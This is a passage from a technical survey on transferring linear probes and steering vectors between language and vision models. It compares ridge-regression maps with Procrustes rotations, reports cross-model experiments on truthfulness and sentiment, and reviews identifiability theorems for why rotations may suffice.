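Suppose B's first coordinate is always twice A's and the second coordinate is the same in both. Then M_AB has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and M_BA has rows (½, 0) and (0, 1).

Under a map that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) if it is a steering vector and (½, 1) if it is a probe. These directions are 37 degrees apart, and a tenfold stretch would put them 79 degrees apart. A vector along either axis keeps its direction under both rules, so using the wrong rule can go unnoticed.

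Mapping a probe incorrectly can reverse the order of its scores. In A, the probe (1, 1) gives the activation (3, 0) a score of 3 and (0, 4) a score of 4. These activations correspond to (6, 0) and (0, 4) in B. The correctly mapped probe, (½, 1), again gives 3 and 4, but the incorrectly mapped probe, (2, 1), gives 12 and 4, so the first activation now scores higher.

### Why a rotation avoids the problem

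The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so if M_AB = Q, then M_BA = Qᵀ. The probe law uses the transpose of M_BA, which is Q again, so both laws produce the same vector. This also holds when the two models differ in width and Q is a partial isometry, because fitting Procrustes in the reverse direction transposes the cross-covariance matrix and therefore the solution. An overall scale factor would change the vector's length but not its direction.

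Two separately fitted regressions are generally not inverses of each other. Suppose models A and B each have one coordinate with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.7. The regression slope is 0.7 in both directions, but the inverse of the first map would have a slope of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Mapping a value from A to B and back therefore leaves 0.49 of it. With many coordinates, a round trip through two least-squares maps multiplies the component along each canonical direction by its squared canonical correlation, and ridge regularization shrinks it further.

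The reverse regression maps the probe to M_BAᵀw_A, which is exactly the vector you would get by regressing A's probe score on B's activations with the same penalty. It downweights directions that the two models hardly share. Inverting the forward regression would instead multiply a direction with a correlation of 0.1 by 10, so these weakly shared directions could dominate the probe. Shrinkage distorts a steering vector, but a probe needs it because it has to read one noisy activation at a time.

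The round-trip penalty that Chen and colleagues use avoids part of the conflict. For the Gemma pair, sending the 2B model's activations to the 9B model and back raised the 2B model's next-word prediction loss by less than 1%. The reverse trip, through the narrower 2B model, raised the 9B model's loss by 13%.

### A test on three model families

Sadeghi and Becker compare the two kinds of transfer between instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fit a separate ridge map for each direction on neutral Wikipedia text and choose its penalty using 3,200 other texts.

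They also steer with the usual mean difference, Δμ, but probe with the Fisher discriminant, a regularised version of Σ⁻¹Δμ that adjusts for the covariance Σ within each class. The choice of vector makes a large difference within a single model. The best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ at the same level of side effects. In Gemma, Δμ barely detected truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60, but still steered the model.

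These two vectors follow the two laws of their own accord. If h_B = M h_A exactly and M is invertible, the mean difference in B is MΔμ and the covariance is MΣMᵀ. Computing the discriminant afresh in B gives

(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹MΔμ = (M⁻¹)ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ,

which is A's discriminant mapped by the probe law. (The regularisation makes this only approximate in practice.)

The table shows how well each transferred vector performs as a share of how well the target network's own vector performs, with chance subtracted for probes. The wrong law is the steering law for probes and the probe law for steering vectors.

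| Concept and pair | Probe, right law | Probe, wrong law | Probe, rotation | Steering, right law | Steering, wrong law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Truthfulness, Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
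| Truthfulness, Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment, Llama → Gemma | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment, Qwen → Llama | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Sentiment, Qwen → Gemma | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment, Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
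| Sentiment, Gemma → Qwen | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

With the right law, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while Δμ kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. Probes kept a larger share in 11 of the 12 cases. Probes also tended to keep more for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a trivia question. They kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance, while Δμ kept 30% to 79% of its power to make the model abstain when its answers were uncertain.

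The result in 11 of 12 cases is weaker evidence than it appears. Before running the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had defined strong sharing as at least 0.8 and weak sharing as below 0.5. By those criteria, nine cases are inconclusive, one shares only the probe, and two share both the probe and the steering vector. The cases also overlap because they come from only three models. In addition, the two ratios measure different things. On the d′ scale, probes keep only 65% to 79%, and they lead in only 9 of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness.

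The maps may also cause some of the steering losses. Their held-out R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Still, a better fit didn't go with better steering. For truthfulness, the Gemma-to-Qwen map had the lowest R² of all (0.13) and the best steering result, while the Llama-to-Gemma map had the highest (0.26) and the worst result. The same Gemma-to-Qwen map also carries a truthfulness probe from Qwen to Gemma, and the probe kept 88%.

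### The wrong-law and rotation controls

For steering, the right law outperformed the wrong one in all 12 cases. The wrong law did worst on probes mapped into Gemma and steering vectors mapped out of it. Both failures involve the same matrices. Using the steering law on a probe from Llama to Gemma applies the Llama-to-Gemma map, and using the probe law on a steering vector from Gemma to Llama applies that map's transpose.

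A likely cause is that Gemma's activations vary a lot in directions unrelated to these concepts. A map into Gemma has to reproduce that variation, so it has large coefficients there. These coefficients dominate the result when a probe is sent forward through the map, and the transpose gives the same directions too much weight in Gemma's steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker have some evidence for this. Two sentiment vectors mapped into Gemma by the correct law had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own Δμ, but had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. They think most of the length of Gemma's own vector lies in directions that don't carry the concept.

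The rotation did about as well as the probe law in ten cases, and was slightly ahead in seven of them, by up to six percentage points. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes going into Gemma, where the rotation kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for the probe law. One would expect a rotation to do worse there because it can't stretch the space. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotation, so their results don't show which map is better for steering.

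### Smaller models, weaker transfer

A solo researcher new to the field got much less encouraging results with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The researcher fitted maps on 10,000 general texts, then ran one model's probe on the other model's mapped activations. This is equivalent to using the probe law, and nobody can apply the wrong law by mistake because the probe itself isn't mapped.

A rank-128 map from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B separated sports news from other news with 97% accuracy, close to the 98.6% of the larger model's own probe. A map from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 71% accuracy for sports news, 64% for toxicity and about 50%, or chance, for sentiment.

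Predicting the next word was harder still.

| Map | Llama 1B → 3B | Gemma 2B → Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 256 (best low rank for Gemma → Qwen) | 51.2% | 4.6% |
| Full ridge | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| Target's own probe | 63.4% | 75.3% |

The Gemma-to-Qwen scores are low partly because the two models often predict different words. The researcher estimated a ceiling of 10.3% from how often their predictions agree, and ridge reached about half of that ceiling. The extra freedom of a full matrix helped between the two Llamas but made almost no difference across model families.

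As a control, the researcher also fitted maps on each task's own texts. For Gemma and Qwen, these should have done better than the general maps, but they fell to 50% on sports news and 59% on toxicity. Overfitting is a plausible reason, since a full map between those models has about 3.5 million coefficients. In a permutation test, similarity between model families was above chance but weak, with a maximum CKA of about 0.2, compared with 0.9 between the Llamas. The maps themselves had no shuffled-pair control. The researcher set aside a pair of equal-width models for Procrustes but reported no probe scores for it, so we can't compare a rotation with ridge from this experiment.

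It also covers only one pair from different families, and it differs from Sadeghi and Becker's study in more than model size. The researcher also measured accuracy, which depends on a threshold. If a map shifts every score upward, a probe can rank the texts perfectly and still label them all positive, which gives 50% accuracy on balanced classes. The sentiment probe might therefore still be usable, and reporting AUROC for the same maps would show whether it is.

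### Choosing a map by purpose

The safest way to detect a concept in a new model is to fit a ridge map from the new model back to the old one, then run the old probe on the mapped activations. A few labelled examples from the new model would be enough to reset the threshold. A rotation is a reasonable substitute when the variance of the two models' activations is spread similarly.

For steering, it is better to map the mean difference (Δμ) than the best probe, using a map fitted from the old model to the new one. In 10 of Sadeghi and Becker's 12 cases, the regularised probe steered less well than Δμ when mapped this way. They used ridge maps for this, whereas Murphy and Brostow also transferred steering vectors with a rotation.

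A rotation is most convenient when the same map has to work for both probes and steering vectors, as it does for an SAE, or when other people will use the map without knowing which kind of vector they have. With regression, one should store both maps and label each vector as a probe or a steering vector.

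## Why a rotation might be enough

In several experiments so far, a rotation mapped concepts from one network to another at least as well as a map that could also stretch the space. One possible reason is that the networks arrange concepts in nearly the same shape, because of what they learned or how people built and trained them. Another is that a rotation has less freedom to fit noise. Both explanations could be true, but they predict different results with more data or other kinds of network.

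### When two networks differ only by a rotation

Let X and Y be two networks' centred vectors for the same n words, with one word per row. The Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ contain the inner products between all pairs of words. One set of vectors is a rotation of the other, apart from an overall scale c, exactly when

YYᵀ = c²XXᵀ.

A rotation preserves inner products, so Y = cXQ gives this equation immediately. For the converse, take the singular value decomposition X = PSAᵀ, keeping only the nonzero singular values, and let

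B = YᵀPS⁻¹/c.

If the Gram matrices are proportional, then YYᵀ = c²PS²Pᵀ. It follows that BᵀB = S⁻¹Pᵀ(PS²Pᵀ)PS⁻¹ = I, so the columns of B are perpendicular and have length 1. The columns of Y also lie in the space that P spans, so PPᵀY = Y. The rotation is then Q = ABᵀ, because

cXQ = cPSAᵀABᵀ = cPSBᵀ = PPᵀY = Y.

If the networks have different widths, or the words don't span the whole space, Q is a partial isometry.

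A rotation therefore works exactly to the extent that both networks have the same relations among concepts. If "dog" and "puppy" are 30 degrees apart in one network and 60 degrees apart in the other, no rotation can map both words correctly. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) argues that networks converge on the same angles between related concepts, while their axes, positions and vector lengths depend on arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The equation above also requires relative lengths to match, but rescaling every row to length 1 removes that requirement.

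For J-lens vectors, which promote particular words, the inner products also describe behaviour. Adding a unit vector in the "dog" direction changes the score of "puppy" by roughly the inner product of the two words' vectors divided by the length of the "dog" vector. Two networks with proportional Gram matrices should therefore show the same side effects when someone pushes both toward "dog".

Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately. An exact rotation would give a Procrustes similarity of 1, whereas Murphy and Brostow report 0.77 between language models and 0.40 when the words are shuffled. They also steered each language model with its own J-lens vectors and compared the side effects across model families, finding rank correlations of only 0.44 to 0.51. A modest correlation is expected, because the J-lens predicts side effects imperfectly even within one model, with a correlation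 of about 0.70. The cosines between words correlate at about 0.76 across language models, so if the prediction errors in two models were unrelated, the expected agreement would be roughly 0.70 × 0.76 × 0.70, or 0.37, which is lower than the observed values.

Truong and Phan found differences even between networks that should match unusually well. In their digit networks, the tight clusters for the ten classes are almost equally far apart. This nearly fixes the Gram matrix in advance, yet rotations between the networks still left an error of about 13%. When they moved each network's classifier into the others, they could identify the source network from the classifier's average scores for each digit. This worked for all 20 ordered pairs, even after they subtracted what the classifiers had in common in each receiving network.

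The equivalence doesn't explain why Gram matrices agree. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that networks trained on different views of one world recover the same relations among concepts, as the Platonic representation hypothesis proposes. They leave testing this to future work, but some of their controls are relevant. J-lens vectors from different families of language models have an average CKA of 0.78 in late layers. The models' output vectors alone have a CKA of 0.64, so much of the agreement is already present in them. Removing the part that word co-occurrence statistics can predict lowers the J-lens CKA only from 0.78 to 0.72, so shared word statistics can't account for most of the agreement.

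If better models recover these relations more accurately, agreement between models should keep rising with size. CKA rises mostly below about 1 billion parameters and then levels off, but a measure based on each word's nearest neighbours is higher for larger models.

### What normalisation fixes

Comparing angles makes sense only if each network's angles are well defined. In a transformer, every block reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. The angles within this stream would be arbitrary if we could transform it by any invertible matrix and adjust the later weights to keep the outputs the same.

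Most language models prevent this by normalising the stream before each block reads it. The common method RMSNorm gives every vector the same length:

n(h) = √d h/‖h‖.

(Vectors are columns here, and the next layer's weights can absorb RMSNorm's learned scaling factors.) Suppose someone replaces h with Mh, where M is invertible. The next layer can compensate only if some matrix T satisfies

n(Mh) = T n(h) for every nonzero h.

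Murphy and Brostow prove that this requires M to be a rotation times a constant. Substituting the formula for n and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

M⁻¹Th = (‖h‖/‖Mh‖) h.

The matrix M⁻¹T therefore rescales every vector without turning it. The factor μ must be the same for all vectors, because different factors for two independent vectors would turn their sum. So ‖Mh‖ = ‖h‖/μ for every h, which means that M is a scaled rotation. Conversely, if M = cQ for a rotation Q and c > 0, then n(Mh) = Q n(h), and the next layer can undo Q.

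For example, let M double the first of two coordinates. After normalisation, vectors along either axis end up where they did before, so T would have to be the identity. But M turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), which still points in a different direction after normalisation, and the identity can't correct that.

LayerNorm also subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) to the vector is one more change that doesn't affect the output. J-lens vectors in these models have coordinates that sum to zero, so their remaining freedom is still a scaled rotation. Raw activations don't have this property, so comparing their angles requires first subtracting each vector's own coordinate average.

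The convolutional video network in Murphy and Brostow's experiments has neither kind of normalisation. It applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after each addition to the stream. An invertible matrix M satisfies ReLU(Mx) = M ReLU(x) for every x only if it reorders the channels and multiplies each by a positive number. Taking x to be a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere shows that M has no negative entries. Taking x to have one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere shows that no row of M has more than one positive entry. Because M is invertible, each row and column has exactly one. Such a matrix can't mix channels, but it can rescale them separately, so this network's angles remain partly arbitrary.

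### Fixed angles need not agree

The normalisation proofs apply to one network at a time. RMSNorm could fix the angle between "dog" and "puppy" at 30 degrees in one model and 60 degrees in another. Both angles would be meaningful, but no rotation could map one model's features onto the other's. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge this gap. Their statement that a model's function fixes its angles is a little too strong. The proof excludes only linear changes of basis, so two networks could still compute the same outputs through different internal steps.

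They tested whether normalisation explains why rotations work by training four small image classifiers, two with LayerNorm and two with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each coordinate separately and doesn't give vectors a common length. If LayerNorm were the reason, a rotation should achieve a smaller share of ridge regression's steering effect with the Dynamic Tanh classifiers. The share was instead 0.10 higher (95% interval 0.06 to 0.13) when they mapped from language models to the classifiers. In the other direction it was 0.03 higher, with an interval that includes zero.

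This test can't settle the matter, because Dynamic Tanh restricts the coordinates even more than LayerNorm does. Up to an overall scale, the only linear changes that can pass through it are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, which are all rotations if we count reflections. The classifiers without LayerNorm therefore still had fixed angles. A better test would use a network whose residual stream has no such restriction.

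The convolutional network comes closer to such a test. Its channels have no fixed relative scale, but its J-lens vectors agreed with the video transformers' vectors at least as well as those agreed with one another. When Murphy and Brostow rotated its vectors into four of the five transformer families, the intended action became the top prediction for 57% to 98% of clips. So a rotation can work well without normalisation to fix the angles, perhaps because ordinary training keeps the channels' scales similar.

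Murphy and Brostow also compared models without normalisation, by measuring how strongly two words' J-lens readings vary together over real text. This measure stays the same under any invertible change of basis. Using it raised the CKA between language-model families from 0.78 to 0.91. The increase fits their finding that whitening improves a rotation, and suggests that the models agree better after allowing for differences in variance. However, the new measure gives more weight to directions that vary strongly in real text, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

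### What the training objective can fix

*Identifiability* results describe how far training determines a network's representation, assuming that training reaches a perfect optimum, usually with unlimited data. If every optimum is a rotation of the same hidden structure, the representations of any two networks that reach one must be rotations of each other.

Language models and most classifiers train with cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives the correct word or class a higher probability. Here too, any invertible matrix can transform the final activation h without changing the predictions, as long as the output vectors change to match. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) give conditions under which, for a large family of models, h can change only linearly if the predictions stay the same. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic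 Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) similarly conclude that training on next-word prediction fixes h at best up to an invertible linear map, assuming that every word is possible in every context and that h has enough coordinates.

Contrastive training can give a stronger guarantee. It brings together the vectors for two related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and pushes unrelated vectors apart. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, assume that a few hidden factors, such as an object's position and colour, generate each input. Their theorem requires several further conditions:

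- The hidden factors form a vector that is equally likely to point in any direction on a sphere.
- Different factors always produce different inputs.
- Related inputs have nearby factors that follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere.
- The network's outputs also lie on a sphere, and training compares each input with infinitely many unrelated ones.

Under these conditions, the loss is lowest when the inner products between the network's vectors are proportional to those between the hidden factors. This is the Gram-matrix condition again, so the network recovers the factors up to a rotation and a scale. When the factors instead fill a box or another convex region, and training uses a matching distance in place of the inner product, the theorem guarantees recovery only up to an affine map.

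However, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves both kinds of result for cross-entropy, so the choice between cross-entropy and contrastive training does not decide which one holds. It assumes that each class has its own centre on a sphere, that examples scatter around each centre in the same von Mises–Fisher way, and that there are enough well-spread centres. If training forces the class output vectors to have length 1, the network recovers the hidden factors up to a scaled rotation. If training restricts neither the output vectors nor the activations, recovery is guaranteed only up to a linear map.

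A restriction on lengths could have the same effect in a language model with RMSNorm. Suppose two such models have equal width and give identical predictions for every text. If their output vectors are varied enough, a single matrix G must map one model's normalised final activations to the other's. These activations all have length √d in both models, so G preserves their lengths. If the activations are also varied enough, G must be a rotation. This fills the gap in the normalisation argument, but only for the final layer and only for models with identical predictions. Real models often predict different words, and most of the steering experiments used earlier layers.

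### A theorem for networks that see different things

Balestriero and LeCun study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which train on positive pairs of related inputs, such as two captions of one photograph. One part of the loss makes the vectors in a pair similar, and another stops all vectors from becoming identical. They prove that an image JEPA and a text JEPA learn the same representation up to a rotation under these assumptions:

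- Both kinds of input describe the same finite set of world states, and each input fully determines its state.
- Positive pairs connect the same states with the same probabilities in both kinds of input.
- All the best solutions are rotations of one another.

The proof is short because the two training problems are identical when written in terms of world states. Balestriero and LeCun show that the last assumption holds when training whitens the vectors and there is a *spectral gap*. The k-dimensional solution uses the k leading directions of a graph whose edges are the positive pairs. A spectral gap means that the next direction is strictly weaker than these, so the choice of k directions is unique.

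Li (2026) objects in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the gap disappears in a case the theorem seems meant to cover. If both members of every positive pair show the same state, the graph has no edges between different states, and the loss is the same however the states are arranged. For example, with the states "dog", "puppy" and "carburetor" and a one-dimensional representation, one network could place them at 1, −1 and 0 and another at 1, 1 and −2, apart from scaling. Both are perfect solutions, but only the first separates a dog from a puppy, and no rotation turns one into the other.

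The theorem still holds if the pairs also connect different but related states and the gap exists. But Li points out that the experiments don't establish this, and that captions violate another assumption because a caption describes only part of a photograph. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge the problem with captions. A good match after fitting a rotation shows that the two representations are similar, but doesn't show that training had to make them similar.

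Their experiments show that the choice of positive pairs matters. They trained text networks on the same captions, then fitted a rotation on about 1,000 photograph-caption pairs and used it to match photographs with captions. The right caption came first 24.6% of the time when the positive pairs were captions of the same photograph, 13.3% when they were altered copies of a single caption, and 11.8% when the network was trained on next-word prediction instead. The first two networks were JEPAs with the same kind of loss, which favours equal variance in every direction, yet the second scored little better than next-word prediction. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning more of what captions and photographs share, not from a loss that leaves only a rotation undetermined.

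Training can also favour a rotation when the loss doesn't require one. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) proves this for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. These networks have infinitely many perfect solutions that are not rotations of one another, but stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds ones that are. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain that this holds between every pair of layers, even when the networks have different widths, depths and training data. They also identify at least six ways it can fail. The theorem doesn't yet cover non-linear networks.

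### Protection from overfitting

A rotation could also outperform regression even when the true relation between two networks includes some stretching. When there are few training pairs, regression amplifies noise along low-variance directions, and a rotation avoids this.

Fitting a rotation still requires enough data. Li considers pairs related by an exact rotation, with equal variance in every source direction and noise of variance σ² in each of the target's k coordinates. With m pairs, the error of the Procrustes rotation is proportional to σ√(k/m), so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. Least squares improves at the same rate in this setting, so the rotation's main advantage must come from real networks having very unequal variances.

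In Balestriero and LeCun's results, fitting a rotation on 30,000 pairs instead of about 1,000 raised the share of correct captions from 24.6% to 34.6%. Their map has about 221,000 free parameters, compared with 295,000 for an unconstrained matrix of the same size, so the constraint removes only a quarter of them.

A rotation is not always the safest choice when data are scarce. Murphy and Brostow mapped features between image classifiers and language models using fewer than 600 class names, and a rotation did worse than a heavily penalised ridge map, which shrinks poorly measured directions.

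### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | As the number of fitting pairs grows | Across kinds of network |
|---|---|---|
| Shared relations among concepts | The rotation stays level with the best linear map, which itself approaches a scaled rotation | The rotation does better where Gram matrices agree more |
| Normalisation | No prediction by itself | The rotation does worse where axes have no fixed scale |
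| Training objective | The rotation stays level only if training leaves no other freedom | The rotation does better after training that restricts lengths or variances |
| Protection from overfitting | The rotation's lead shrinks and the linear map may overtake it | The rotation does better where variances are very unequal and pairs are few |

Noise in the source causes shrinkage in regression that more pairs don't remove, so a rotation could keep its advantage over regression in steering even with unlimited data.

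The clearest test would be to fit both maps on increasing numbers of pairs from the same two networks, but few studies have done this. Rubab and colleagues' face-matching results with a tenth of the data are consistent with the overfitting explanation for plain regression, but not for ridge regression.

Across Murphy and Brostow's experiments, the rotation's share of ridge's effect shows no clear trend with the number of fitting pairs. It was 98% with 318 pairs, about 85% with fewer than 600, 92% with 6,000 and 83% with 6,980. If overfitting were the main explanation, the share should fall steadily as pairs are added. But the experiments used different models and scores, so overfitting can't be ruled out as the main explanation.

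The predictions about training objectives have been tested even less. Murphy and Brostow studied language models and image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, which guarantees only a linear relation, yet a rotation did nearly as well as ridge between many of them. This is consistent with the theorems, since two networks can be more closely related than the training objective guarantees. A direct test would be to train matching networks with and without a restriction on lengths, then compare how much a linear map improves on a rotation in each case.

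### Were the other maps given a fair chance?

The rotation may have won some comparisons only because the other methods were weak. The regression in Atlas-Alignment had no ridge penalty. In matching brain responses between people, adding a ridge penalty to the regression removed the rotation's lead. Murphy and Brostow tuned their penalties, and ridge regression beat the rotation on most of their scores.

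Weak baselines can't easily explain every case where a rotation beat regression. The affine map between the Goldfish language models had a ridge penalty and still retrieved fewer sentences than the rotation. At mid-depth, Murphy and Brostow's rotation also beat tuned ridge regression at making the target word the top choice. However, they tuned the penalty to maximise cosine similarity with the receiver's own vectors, and tuning it to make the target word the top choice might have closed the gap.

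Rotations have had unfair tests too, such as Murphy and Brostow's experiment with an image generator, where they tuned the steering strength for ridge.
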